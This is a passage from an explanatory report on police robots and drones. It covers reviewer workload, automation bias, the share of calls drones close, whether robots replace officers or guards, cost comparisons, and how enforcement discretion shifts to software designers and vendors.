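If a reviewer needs 20 seconds to open a clip, look at the rider and decide, three reviewers would be busy 97 percent of the time. Warnings come in bursts, and people who are nearly always busy can't catch up after a burst. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of more than three minutes. By then the light has changed and the rider has gone. A fourth reviewer would cut the average wait to about nine seconds.

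The squad would therefore need about one reviewer for every four robots. If every robot were as busy, SUPCON's planned fleet of almost 200 would need about 40 reviewers at any moment, each looking at pictures of heads for a whole shift.

The opening days were unusually busy, but even at the lower average rate for the whole period to late August, with the same working hours, the squad would have produced a request every 18 seconds. Two reviewers could handle that, but they would have little time to think about each request.

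Reviewing the stored records is much easier. Even if every rider ignored all three reminders, there would be at most one record every 21 seconds. Nobody is waiting at a traffic light for the answer, so the reviewer can check the records the next morning.

### Why a reviewer may approve a mistake

Reviewers can miss errors even when there are enough of them. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft. Some had only the gauges, which were always right, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem that the gauges showed, students who had the aid missed it 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time.

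A later study by the same group found that two people working together were as likely to miss or repeat the aid's mistakes as one person alone. This is a bad sign for the EU's two-person check on face matches. The EU rule requires the two to verify the match separately, which might help, but if both see the same alert with the same high score, they may make the same mistake.

Those participants were not police officers. The best field evidence from policing may be a 2019 report on live face recognition in London by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex. In the trials they observed, the software produced 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible enough to act on, but four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Police stopped and identified the other 22, and 14 of them were the wrong person and had to prove who they were. If all 16 rejected matches were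 also wrong, the officers caught 16 of 30 known errors, or about half, which is much better than no review.

In a 2023 experiment, Friso Selten and colleagues gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive-policing system. Officers tended to follow the advice when it agreed with their own judgement, and explanations of the system's reasoning did not increase their trust in it. An experienced officer may therefore reject a foolish alert, but if she already thinks that young men in hoodies steal cars, she will probably accept an alert about one.

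The AI Act tries to counter automation bias by keeping overseers aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much of this duty on the companies that provide AI and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes. This seems right, since being told about automation bias won't help a reviewer who has seven seconds to check each clip.

A department could also hide the software's score until the reviewer has made her own decision. It could mix known false alerts into the queue and count how many she approves. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check. Without a test like this, a department may not know whether the reviewer examined the alerts she approved.

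### Ten patrols on one screen

Software could also help by choosing what a reviewer sees. For *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this and showed it to nine police professionals from five agencies in Virginia. One officer they had interviewed beforehand said he could pull up four videos at once but "can't fully make sense of each one".

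To get realistic footage, the researchers drove one robot along ten campus routes by day and by night, while 22 student actors staged fights, thefts and other incidents among passers-by. They treated the ten routes as if ten robots had filmed them at the same time. A version of Google's Gemini 2.0, given a list of 38 kinds of event to look for, then produced a card for each suspected incident with a picture, an explanation and a confidence level.

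The researchers tested the software on 1,183 half-minute segments, 379 of which contained an incident.

| Software | Share of alerts that were right | Share of incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 without the additions | 70% | 36% |
| The researchers' system | 47% | 66% |

The researchers chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer incidents. Their averages imply that the system wrongly flagged roughly 280 of the 804 uneventful segments, or about 35 percent. At that rate, on a quiet night when nearly every segment is uneventful, each robot would raise about 50 false alerts an hour. Ten robots would together raise one every seven seconds, the same rate as Hangzhou's warnings.

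The real burden on reviewers could be lighter. The segments overlap, so several alerts may concern the same scene, and a reviewer could dismiss them together. Gemini 2.0 is also several generations old, and a current model might do considerably better on the same videos.

The officers liked the system and completed three test tasks without help. All of them felt that it saved work compared with watching everything, and six said they could dismiss many false alarms at a glance. But these impressions come from a session of two hours or less, and a glance may be less reliable at the end of an eight-hour shift. One detective said that when a detection is labelled high confidence, "I can rely more on the detection and just validate". That is sensible only if someone has checked how often high-confidence detections are correct, because the model assigns the label itself.

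Missed incidents are a bigger problem, since no card appears for them. The system missed about a third, often because they were brief, badly lit or at the edge of the picture. Another participant said he would still know where to start looking when it missed something. That works if a victim has reported a crime, but an officer watching robots live wouldn't know there was anything to look for.

The participants wanted people to keep the final decision. Several also asked for safeguards such as regular audits, strict access controls and a case number for every search.

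### Approve, interrupt or audit?

A person can control a robot by approving each action beforehand, interrupting it, or auditing its actions afterwards. The best choice depends on how often the robot acts, how long each action takes and how much harm a mistake does.

Audit is the most practical way to keep a human in charge of spoken warnings, because they are frequent and over in seconds, and a wrong one usually causes a rider only a moment's embarrassment. Each month an independent reviewer could watch a random sample of about 1,070 warnings, enough to estimate the share of wrong ones to within three percentage points. At 20 seconds each, that would take about six hours. If the share was too high, the police could switch the warnings off until the company fixed them. To find missed offences as well, the reviewer would need footage of riders who got no warning, so the police would have to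 keep a small random sample of video for a while. New York's rule against storing anything would make this audit impossible.

A person needs to approve records that could lead to a fine and alerts that could lead to a stop. The officer should see the picture or video before acting and be free to do nothing.

Approval also suits drone launches, because there are few of them. Pueblo's gunshot detectors produced four or five alerts a day, and asking a pilot first adds at most about 20 seconds. Giving the pilot a short time to veto the flight would be faster, but the drone would then launch even if the pilot hadn't responded because they were busy with another call.

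If those 20 seconds matter, police could let the drone take off immediately but require a person's approval before it films anyone. The aviation waiver already makes a pilot responsible for the flight. The drone typically takes over a minute to reach the scene, and in that time a person could listen to the recording, check for emergency calls and either turn the camera on or bring the drone home. This wouldn't delay help, though the drone could still fall on someone.

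Interruption works best for slow, continuous acts. Someone watching a K5 robot cross a car park at three miles an hour can stop it before it reaches a pushchair, if she isn't also watching 11 others. A stop button must also leave the machine in a safe state, which for a drone means landing in a suitable place.

The use of force needs the strictest control. A stop button can't prevent injury once a Taser has fired, because the darts can cross a room in about a tenth of a second. Requiring an operator's approval isn't enough if she sees only a label reading "armed person" and a button marked "yes", because she would be relying on the software to judge whether the person is armed. An audit would come too late. In Colledanchise's imagined airsoft game, it would establish that a woman's rifle was a toy only after the drone had fired its Taser at her. If police use force through a robot at all,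 the operator should choose the target and the moment herself from live video, which means controlling the robot remotely.

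## Are robots replacing police officers?

Robots have taken over some police tasks, but there appears to be no public report of a department dismissing an officer or abolishing a sworn post because a robot could do the work. American police forces grew in 2025 while their drone programmes spread. So far, the jobs most at risk are those of private guards and some robot operators.

### Tasks, posts, vacancies and dismissals

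When a robot takes over a task from an officer, such as checking whether a traffic light is broken, the officer keeps her job and spends the time on something else. A department cuts a post when it permanently removes the job from its budget. It can also keep the post but leave it vacant after someone retires, or dismiss the person who holds it.

Examples of robots taking over police tasks are easy to find. *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026) registers a study of an unusually explicit one, planned by San Francisco's police. From May to August 2026, drones would handle some types of lower-priority call in one district, and the registration describes those types as removed from officers' duties. For each eligible call, the drone pilot would flip a coin to decide whether to send a drone, which would allow a fair comparison unless pilots ignored the coin when a call looked unsuitable. The registration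 gives no results.

Police forces have cut posts, but there is no documented case of a force giving robots as the reason. England and Wales had 3,765 dedicated roads policing officers in March 2026, down from 5,005 a decade earlier, according to Police Professional's *Traffic officer numbers fall to lowest level in at least a decade* (2026). London's Metropolitan Police is reportedly considering disbanding its roads and transport command to save money. If it did, and bought traffic robots a few years later, it could truthfully say that the robots had replaced nobody, even though they would be doing work that officers once did.

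Robots have come closest to replacing police officers by helping to cover unfilled vacancies. Captain Tony Galladora started the drone programme in Montgomery County, Maryland, to help fill staffing gaps, according to the University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*. San Francisco's police, who also use drones, are 500 officers short, according to Skydio's sales guide *Drone as First Responder in action*. Neither account suggests that the department stopped hiring because it had drones. No department appears to have said that it would leave a vacancy open because it had drones, and no officer is known to have been dismissed in favour of a robot.

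### Are there fewer police officers?

The number of American officers rose by 1.4 percent in 2025, according to the Police Executive Research Forum's *PERF national survey shows police staffing rebounds to its 2022 level* (2026). The survey covers 197 agencies, nearly all of them American, which together employ more than 138,000 officers. They hired 17.6 percent more officers in 2025 than in 2024, but their total number of officers was still below its level at the start of 2020. Only about a quarter of the chiefs who received the survey answered it, so it may not represent police forces as a whole.

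FBI data show a similar recovery. Jeff Asher reports in *New FBI Data Shows Large Police Departments Are Growing Again* that of 86 departments in cities of at least 250,000 people, 51 grew in 2025 and 33 shrank. The 15 largest still had nearly 10 percent fewer officers than in 2019. Asher thinks many of the officers who left big cities after the pandemic went to smaller cities and county agencies. Robots can't explain the drop since 2019, because most of it happened before many departments had a drone programme.

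Police forces can also shrink for reasons other than technology. In 2020 American agencies hired 55,000 full-time officers and lost 57,400, according to *Hiring and Retention of State and Local Law Enforcement Officers, 2020* (Arietti and Goodison, 2026). They had a smaller net loss in 2013.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of patrol officers to grow 3 percent, from 698,800 in 2024 to 720,800 in 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends 33-3051.00*. It expects the number of detectives to fall 1 percent, although patrol robots and drones barely affect detective work. These projections start from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how the robots of 2026 will affect police jobs.

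The United States has no reliable national count of police vacancies. Crime in America's *We're Not Reporting All the Crime* cites a figure of 64,000. This is suspiciously close to the Bureau's projection of 62,200 openings a year for police and detectives, which Lakeland Community College's *Occupational Outlook* quotes. The projection counts jobs that will open over a year, most of which will soon be filled. If the 64,000 figure comes from that projection, it doesn't measure how many jobs are vacant.

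The number of police officers in England and Wales fell by more than 500 in the year to March 2026, from roughly 146,000, and almost 25,000 officers have resigned since 2021, according to the Police Federation's *Thin blue line gets thinner as officer numbers continue to fall* (2026). The figures in the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026) are mostly full-time equivalents, so part of a small fall could come from officers working fewer hours.

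A police force could replace officers with robots without dismissing anyone, because many officers leave each year. A projected 53,700 openings a year for American patrol officers include only about 2,200 new jobs. The rest would replace people who leave the occupation, about 7 percent of patrol officers each year. An average department that stopped hiring would therefore lose about a fifth of its officers in three years. Because replacement may not involve dismissals, a better sign of it would be a fall in the number of budgeted police posts after the robots arrive.

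### Do drones close a quarter of calls?

The best evidence that robots do officers' work is the claim that drones close about a quarter of calls without a patrol car. The claim goes back at least to 2020, when police in Chula Vista, California, reported that about 2,500 drone flights had made it unnecessary to send a patrol unit to 589 calls, or 24 percent (*A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista*, 2020). Don Redmond, who managed the programme, later rounded the share up to "almost 25%" in *Chula Vista's high-flying first responder reduces costs and response times*.

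DroneXL reports that Skydio analysed 6,000 flights at 61 agencies and found that drones cleared 23 percent of calls without a patrol car. Skydio's guide also quotes Darrell Lowe, the police chief of Redmond, Washington, as saying the programme has "reduced ground response by 25%", which sounds like a quarter of all police trips. According to another passage in the guide, drones let his department cancel the officers' response 25 percent of the time when a drone arrives on scene. The second claim is much more modest and more plausible.

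Other departments report figures from 10 to 38 percent. Brookhaven's figure is the police department's own estimate, which Axon published in its marketing. Skydio published Lakewood's figure in its guide and Minnetonka's in *Minnetonka's Drone as First Responder program responds to 413 calls* (2026). Schenectady's comes from a public dashboard, which the National League of Cities' *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026) describes.

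| Programme | Drone flights or calls counted | Closed without a patrol car |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, Georgia | Not given | About 10% |
| Chula Vista, California, to May 2026 | Over 25,000 | About 18.5% |
| Montgomery County, Maryland | 652 | 19.5% |
| Minnetonka, Minnesota | 413 | Nearly 20% |
| Skydio's 61 agencies | 6,000 | 23% |
| Redmond, Washington | Not given | 25% |
| Schenectady, New York | 1,529 | 32.5% |
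| Lakewood, Colorado | 590 | 38% |

A quarter is thus a fair middle figure for drone flights, but drones fly to only a small share of calls. Chula Vista's drones have closed 4,629 calls since 2018, or fewer than two a day. The 589 calls they closed in the programme's first 19 months were less than 1 percent of the calls the city normally gets in that time about disturbances, welfare checks and psychological evaluations alone. Skydio advertises that its software has processed more than 25 million calls, which it describes as places where an operator could send a drone.

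The share of calls that drones can clear without an officer depends heavily on which calls a department sends them to. Schenectady set up its programme to clear calls, according to the drone maker BRINC, and sends drones to property checks, emergency calls where the caller hung up and other low-risk incidents. Brookhaven sends them to look at traffic lights reported as broken. In Chula Vista's own example, a fight in a park would normally need at least two officers, but none if the drone shows that everyone has left. In all these cases, the drone saves officers a trip by showing that they have nothing to do there.

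Chula Vista's later figures show how much the choice of calls may matter. The Chula Vista Police Department (2024) reported that by July 2024, drones had made it unnecessary to send a patrol officer in 4,336 of about 20,000 missions, or 22 percent. Going by the total published in May 2026, the next 5,000 missions added only 293 such cases, or 6 percent (Chula Vista Police Department, 2026). Between the two periods, the share of missions that played a role in an arrest rose from 14 to 26 percent. The police may have begun to send drones to more serious calls, where an officer has to come anyway, and they may also have changed how they count.

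Some calls closed without sending an officer may have needed one. An emergency call may end because a violent partner has taken the phone, and the house will look quiet from the air. In Montgomery County the pilot can phone the caller to find out more, but this helps only if the caller can speak freely. Departments could estimate their mistakes by counting how often police have to return to the same address within a day, but none of these figures includes such a check.

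### How much officer time does that free?

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer, ran what the University of South Carolina calls the first randomised trial of drones as first responders. It took place in Montgomery County from December 2025 to April 2026. Drones typically arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. Pilots decided that 19.5 percent of the 652 drone deployments needed no officer in person.

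The drones closed about 127 calls in five months, or fewer than one a day. If each call would have taken two officers half an hour, the drones saved 127 officer-hours, roughly a seventh of the 870 or so hours that one full-time officer works in that period. A single full-time drone pilot would work far more hours than the drones saved. The programme may still be worth having, since drones also give officers useful information on the other 80 percent of calls, but it could hardly replace a patrol shift.

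Mourtgos found that response times improved even on calls without a drone, which the university takes as a sign that drones relieve patrol officers of work. But the drones closed fewer than one call a day, which seems too few to speed up policing across a county of over a million people. The drones may have relieved officers mainly in a few busy places or hours, or shortened the calls that officers did attend. Mourtgos has since studied a large urban department, partly to find out whether drones reduce officers' workload.

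Police say they spend the freed time on other police work. Lowe mentions proactive patrol, emergency calls and community engagement. Sergeant Peter Montalto, who runs Schenectady's programme, says the officer "is freed up to do something else". No department appears to publish a record of how officers used these hours, so we can't tell how much went to patrol rather than paperwork or a less hectic shift. An overworked officer may need an easier shift, but it wouldn't shorten a resident's wait for a patrol car.

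It is not clear that a drone programme costs less than the patrol time it saves. In 2021 Chula Vista's council approved $1.5 million a year for its programme, which paid for two officers to operate the drones remotely, a sergeant, a lieutenant and pilots on the roofs. The programme averages about 610 closed calls a year, so it costs nearly $2,500 per closed call. Brookhaven estimates that a drone response costs only about 10 percent as much as sending an officer and a car, according to CJTTEC. Both figures can be right if Brookhaven counts mainly the cost of one more flight, while Chula Vista's budget covers the whole programme. But a city can save that 90 percent only by spending less on officers; otherwise it pays for the drones as well as the officers.

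### Two officers' worth of work in Hangzhou

Hangzhou has gone further than most cities in giving robots a regular police duty. Its traffic robots make eight kinds of hand signal. Chen Sanchuan, an officer who demonstrated one, told People's Daily that the robots can stay on duty steadily for long periods and take over "a large amount of routine work", which lets officers concentrate on accidents and emergencies.

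The published hours give his claim limited support. In late June, the newspaper reported a total of 647.7 hours. If that covers all 15 robots over eight weeks, each robot worked about 43 hours, and together they worked about as much as two officers on a 40-hour week.

But the number of warnings suggests that the total covers only the first few days. If it covered six days, each robot would have worked about seven hours a day, close to a full shift. SUPCON could settle the question by publishing each robot's hours by date.

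Even if the robots worked a full shift, that wouldn't show they had replaced anyone. Chen was still directing traffic at the same junction, and the city has not reported cutting any traffic posts. To show that robots had replaced officers, Hangzhou would have to compare the number of officers it sends to those junctions now with the number it sent a year ago.

### What would a robot save at one post?

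The financial case for replacement looks much better at a fixed post, such as the entrance to a car park. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 2,080 of them, so staffing a post around the clock takes 4.2 people. Private guards in the United States earn about $40,000 a year on average, according to 404 Media, so wages for the post come to about $168,000 a year. San Antonio's airport was considering leasing a robot for a year for $21,000, an eighth of that amount.

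The median American police officer or detective earned $77,270 in 2024, so staffing the same post with police would cost about $325,000 a year. These figures leave out pensions, sick leave and holidays, which add to the cost of employing people. They also leave out the cost of the staff a robot needs.

The table assumes that one remote supervisor, on a guard's pay, watches ten robots at all hours, so each site pays a tenth of the cost of that post. It also assumes that repairs, cleaning and freeing robots stuck on kerbs cost $5,000 a year. Someone has to go to the site when the robot finds an intruder. The table first assumes that five sites share this person, then shows the result if she has to stay at one.

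| Yearly cost | Guard's post | Police officer's post |
|---|---|---|
| People only | $168,000 | $325,000 |
| Robot lease | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Share of a remote supervisor | $16,800 | $16,800 |
| Repairs and rescues | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A fifth of a responder | $33,600 | $65,000 |
| **Total with a shared responder** | **$76,400** | **$107,800** |
| **Total with a responder on site** | **$210,800** | **$367,800** |

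A robot with a shared responder saves more than half the cost of the guards and two thirds of the cost of the officers. Most of that saving comes from sharing the responder, and it lasts only while she can reach each site quickly enough. If a responder stays on site, the robot is just an added cost. The lease price matters less. At the $9 an hour that New York's mayor quoted for the subway robot, a year of round-the-clock patrol would cost $79,000, and the shared arrangement would still be cheaper than guards. But New York also posted two officers beside its robot, and doing that around the clock would add $650,000.

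The calculation assumes that the robot can do what the guard did between emergencies, which San Antonio's robot couldn't, and that somebody was already paying for a guard. A city that puts a robot in a previously unguarded car park adds an expense without replacing anyone.

The owner of a private site may also pass some security costs to the public. If the owner of an apartment complex replaces four guards with a robot and has the robot's supervisor call the police about intruders, the owner pays for the robot and the city pays for the police response. The guards lose their jobs, and police officers have more work to do.

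### A robot company buys a guard company

Knightscope, which makes the K5 patrol robot, announced early in 2026 that it had bought Event Risk, a nationwide security guard firm, according to 404 Media. It plans to sell human guarding, robots and software together. Its chief executive, William Santana Li, said in an email that neither technology nor people can do everything.

The purchase followed a series of cancelled contracts, and Knightscope has reported net losses since it was founded in 2013. The purchase suggests that clients want someone who can talk to people and open doors, which robots alone don't offer. Guards could still lose their jobs, because a company that already holds the contract for a site with six guards is in a good position to propose four guards and a robot the next year. If Knightscope published how many guard hours it supplies at each site before and after a robot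 arrives, outsiders could see whether robots are replacing guards.

Daxbot, whose robots patrolled sites in Salem and Tempe, has found work further from policing. Since September 2025, at least nine American cities have hired it to send out robots that check whether pavements are accessible to disabled people.

### What do police, unions, vendors and critics want?

Police leaders generally present robots as a way to help the officers they have or make up for those they can't hire. In CBS News' *Pilot program using drones helps Denver police respond to emergency calls*, Denver's police chief, Ron Thomas, describes drones as working "along with officer hiring and retention strategies". John English, an acting captain in Chula Vista, predicts in *How teleoperated robots will change patrol response* that robots will complement officers rather than replace them, because robots still need human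 judgement. His article is about remote-controlled robots, each of which needs an officer at the controls, so his prediction is less convincing for robots that patrol alone.

Vendors, like their police customers, say that robots will not replace officers. Skydio's guide says its tools "don't replace first responders". In WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds*, Li argues that the United States has too few officers, about one for every 400 people, and that robots should take the "monotonous, boring, sometimes dangerous" work so that police can send people where they need them. These statements are weak evidence of what will happen, because a company that sells to police chiefs has good reason not to advertise that its product will shrink their departments. A city's finance director may later see the same product as a way to employ fewer officers.

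Police unions have said much less about robots than factory workers have. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers in England and Wales, attributes the fall in officer numbers to a failure to keep the people who join. No major police union appears to have publicly blamed a robot for the loss of a member's job. In South Korea, by contrast, Hyundai's plans for humanoid robots in its car plants have set off rolling strikes, 404 Media reports. Police unions may react too if a city tries to count a robot towards the minimum number of officers on a shift.

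Critics mostly worry that robots will increase surveillance, and few argue that officers will lose their jobs. EFF's Matthew Guariglia told WORLD that police robots are "kind of a solution in need of a problem". He cited Honolulu police, who bought a $150,000 robot dog and used it to take people's temperatures at a homeless shelter. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told Proof News that robots can sometimes deter crime without a salary, but that it isn't clear they do better than people.

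People who run guard companies are the most openly sceptical about replacement. Steve Rosta, a retired highway patrol officer who co-owns one in Ohio, accepts that a robot's cameras may deter some crime but can't imagine it being more reliable than a guard. He has a business to protect, but he also knows what clients ask guards to do.

### Which jobs are exposed, and which are new?

Private guards seem more likely than police officers to be replaced by robots. Much of their work is watching one place and reporting what happens, and they usually have no special legal powers that a robot would lack. Their employers can also cut jobs easily because many people leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 423,600 openings a year in protective services, a group that includes guards, police and firefighters, mostly to replace people who leave these occupations. But private guarding is growing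 for now, partly because cities are hiring guards themselves, 404 Media notes. Cheap guards may therefore threaten police jobs more than robots do.

Traffic direction and parking enforcement are the police tasks robots are most likely to take over. Both follow fairly clear rules in a small area. Robots in Hangzhou already signal to drivers, and Salem's photographed cars that broke a car park's rules. Civilians enforce parking in many cities, so automating it there would not eliminate sworn officers' jobs. Traffic officers also deal with crashes, drunk drivers and blocked ambulances, so a city that used robots to direct traffic could still need nearly as many officers nearby.

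A robot can watch a fixed post, such as a door or the edge of a crime scene overnight, and an officer may be glad to give up the job. But police often post an officer there to stop people from walking in, and a robot that can only speak and send an alert may not be enough. General patrol is harder to hand over, because an officer may go from a lost child to a burglary to a man threatening to jump from a bridge in one shift. Even if a robot could cover the same route, it might not be able to exercise an officer's judgement in such cases.

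Drone programmes are also creating new jobs. The Los Angeles Police Department turned its year-long drone trial into a permanent unit on 13 August 2026. Chula Vista's first drone pilots included officers on light duty, who couldn't work in the field. Some agencies told CJTTEC that a drone programme helps them recruit officers. Miami Beach requires at least 80 hours of training for its pilots. CJTTEC expects that running a drone programme could become a profession with its own standards and career path.

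Not all of these jobs go to sworn officers. Civilians can fly the drones, though CJTTEC notes that an officer has the authority to decide whether the video gives grounds for an arrest. Contractors often look after the rooftop drones. Knightscope's employees check the robot's alerts and decide whether to have it give a warning or to call the police. A city could therefore have fewer police officers while keeping the same number of people working on public safety.

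Some of the new drone jobs may not last long. Adam Bry, Skydio's chief executive, says more reliable drones could let departments expand without adding an operator for each drone (Lawrence, 2026, *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*). The jobs of staff who launch drones from rooftops are at even greater risk, because an automatic dock can launch and recharge a drone without them. One agency told CJTTEC that it spends about $775,000 a year on four launch sites, including contract staff. If the agency replaced those staff with docks, automation would clearly have cut jobs, but not those of police officers.

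## What changes when an officer's duties pass to a machine or a company?

When a robot takes over part of an officer's job, the choices she used to make on the street pass to the people who write its rules and set its thresholds. If a company leases the robot to the police and controls its software, some of those people don't work for the public. An unfair choice also affects more people, because every robot with the same software repeats it.

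### From the street to the settings

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, teachers and welfare workers in effect make public policy. Legislators write the rules, but these workers have too many cases to apply them fully, and some cases don't fit the rules. In this view, a city's helmet policy is what its officers do when they see a rider without a helmet.

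Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers change officials' discretion in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They studied Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials there once decided cases by hand, and later filled in screens that limited what they could decide. In what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, while the staff design the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. The designers still have discretion because they have to turn a vague law into exact instructions, but they use it before any particular citizen's case comes up.

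Suppose a woman in Hangzhou is rushing her son to hospital on her e-bike because he is having an asthma attack, and neither is wearing a helmet. An officer who stops her can see that the boy is struggling to breathe, and might wave her on, call an ambulance or clear the junction. One of the city's traffic robots would tell her to put on a helmet. If she were still there after three reminders, it would send a record to the police, and the person reviewing it would see two people without helmets. Whoever wrote the rule either didn't think of an emergency like this or thought it too rare to include, so nobody would have decided that a sick child is no excuse.

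Officers who enforce traffic law in person ask drivers to explain themselves. For *Camera or cop* (2026), Truelove, Anderson and colleagues interviewed 26 police officers in Queensland, Australia, who had enforced the ban on using a phone while driving. The officers consistently said they let drivers give their side of the story and checked whether there had been an emergency. They then asked for proof, in case the driver was lying.

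SUPCON could add an emergency exception, but if riders could claim it by pressing a button, many without an emergency would do so. It would be safer to let the woman explain herself to a reviewer before any fine, perhaps with a hospital receipt. This gives some discretion back to a person, but the reviewer never saw the boy and can't clear the junction for him. Review also helps only people with the time and confidence to contest a record.

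Automation also concentrates discretion in the people who configure the machines. An officer who gave 20 warnings a day, 230 days a year, would need 37 years to give the 170,000 warnings that SUPCON claims for its robots' first four months. If an engineer had lowered the threshold for a warning enough to produce a tenth more, the robots would have given another 17,000. A police chief who ordered that many extra warnings would expect questions from the council, but an engineer might not, because a threshold looks like a technical setting.

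Automated enforcement can also make a law harsher without changing its wording. Truelove and colleagues report that cameras in Australia led to 312,945 penalties for using a phone while driving in 2022, while police officers issued 49,397. A legislature may have set a heavy fine because it expected police to catch few offenders. If a driver who glances at her phone once a day has a one in 500 chance of a fine each time, she will pay about once every 16 months. If cameras raise the chance to one in 20, she will pay about 18 times a year. A city that uses robots to enforce an offence should reconsider the fine as well as the threshold.

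### One officer's bias or a whole fleet's

In *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (2021), Adensamer and Klausner distinguish the "retail bias" of individual human decisions from the "wholesale bias" of an automated system. They imagine a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows. At 12 cases a day for 250 days, her bias affects about 3,000 people a year, some of whom may be able to ask for another caseworker. If software with the same bias decides every case at 30 offices with ten caseworkers each, it affects up to 900,000 people a year, and none can avoid it.

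Traffic robots that run the same software could all make the same mistake. Suppose a rider wears a helmet that looks like a baseball cap. One officer may mistake it for a cap, but the next will probably look more closely. The robots may misread it at every junction she passes, day after day.

Human bias can be more than the personal quirk it seems to be in the eyebrow example. If many officers share a prejudice, the combined effect of their separate decisions is close to wholesale bias, and a person can't escape it by meeting a different officer. American police stop Black people more often across many departments. So the fair comparison is between the software and the police force as it is.

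Bias is also easier to detect when the same software makes every decision. Suppose officials penalise 6 percent of a minority and 5 percent of everyone else, and the minority makes up a tenth of all cases. A caseworker who handles 3,000 cases a year would penalise 18 members of the minority instead of 15, a difference that could easily be chance. Software with the same bias that handles 900,000 cases would penalise 5,400 instead of 4,500, which is too large a difference to be chance. An auditor can also run the software again on the same video after changing one detail, such as the colour of a rider's skin. If the auditor finds bias, one update can correct every robot. But the auditor needs access to the software and the footage, and some way of knowing which group people belong to.

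Software that treats everyone the same can still produce unequal policing. Isaacs and colleagues warn that deploying police robots more in some places than in others may add to racial inequality. If a city sends its robots only to poor districts, people there will get warnings for things that people elsewhere do unnoticed.

Adensamer and Klausner also want the debate to consider the workers who have to use these systems. Even if the rules let an officer ignore a robot's alert, she will have to explain herself if she does so and a burglary follows. If she acts on a mistaken alert, she can cite it as her reason. A department that wants its officers to keep using their judgement has to protect those who reasonably reject an alert that later turns out to be right.

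### Can a machine hold an officer's role?

*Why police robots will not become human-like*, a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, argues that machines cannot hold a police officer's role. In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025), the philosopher Seumas Miller uses a theory of cooperation to reach a similar conclusion.

Miller starts with two men lifting a piano onto a truck. They act jointly because each does his part toward a shared end, believing the other is doing his. An institution is a much larger joint enterprise that serves a collective good, which for the police is the community's security. Its roles carry rights and duties that come partly from that good. An officer may arrest an offender because arrests help keep people secure, but moral principles, such as the ban on taking innocent life, limit what she may do.

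On Miller's account, a robot could help to lift the piano, in a loose sense of "help", but couldn't be an officer. He gives several connected reasons:

- Holding a role means being subject to authority, and a robot is subject only to control. A sergeant can give a constable an order that she has a duty to obey, whereas an engineer simply changes the robot's settings.
- The rights and duties of a role usually depend on moral ones, and robots aren't moral agents.
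- An officer has to judge whether an end justifies a means, for example whether catching a speeding driver is worth a dangerous chase. Robots can't make moral judgements like this one.
- Designers might try to get round the problem by finding physical signs that reliably go with moral facts, so that a robot could respond to the signs. Miller thinks the obstacles to this are very serious and perhaps insurmountable.

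He limits these claims to existing robots and their near successors because nobody can yet test claims about later ones. The restriction is sensible, but it means progress in AI can weaken his argument.

The claim about moral judgement already looks weaker. If someone describes the woman's ride to hospital to a current language model, it can easily recognise that she has a good excuse, explain why, and tell her excuse from that of a man who was late for lunch. It doesn't need a list of physical signs, because it works from a description in words. Miller could reply that the model has only learned which words go with which verdicts and doesn't act out of concern for the boy. He may be right, but a correct verdict would help the boy whether or not the model cared about him. Police could test whether the model's verdicts are correct by comparing them with those of experienced officers on the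 same cases.

Judging a written story is much easier than policing a junction, where the robot would have to notice the wheezing, ask about it and decide whether to believe the answer. Methods for testing such abilities are also still developing. British police forces already use language models, and *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about how to evaluate them for police work.

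Miller's point about authority is stronger. Chatbots refuse some requests, so a robot might refuse an unlawful order, but its refusals depend on how a company trained it, and the company could remove them in the next update. A constable who refuses an unlawful order uses her own judgement, which her department can't quickly replace.

Even if Miller is right, robots could take over most of what officers do. According to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026), Singapore aims to have AI-based humanoid robots helping with dangerous police work and prison tasks by 2028. Miller's argument permits this because the robots would have tasks but not roles. A police force could hand over one task after another until its officers did little except approve what the machines had done. The officers would keep their roles but use much less judgement in them.

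Even if a robot judged excuses better than any officer, we might still want a person to do it, because she lives under the same laws as the people she polices and can lose her job or go to prison for abusing her power. In Digital Trends' *Robotic police officers are slowly being normalized*, EFF's Matthew Guariglia says of police robots, "You can't reprimand them." *Policing Police Robots* points out that police use force against members of the public they serve, whereas soldiers use it against a hostile enemy. The public has a stronger claim than an enemy does to a say in who uses that force.

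Williams and Haring (2023), in *No Justice, No Robots*, go further and argue that roboticists should refuse to work with the police at all. They say that collaboration requires trust, and that distrust of the police is well founded. Better robots would, if anything, strengthen this argument, because they would give more power to an institution that Williams and Haring distrust. The argument will not persuade people who trust their local police, and no test of a robot's abilities could settle that disagreement. But someone who wants to keep robots out of the role permanently needs an argument of this kind, because one based on what machines can't do may fail when they improve.

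### Who controls a leased robot?

Knightscope owns the patrol robots it leases, writes their software and employs the people who check their alerts. It can therefore influence whom the police meet, even though it has no police powers.

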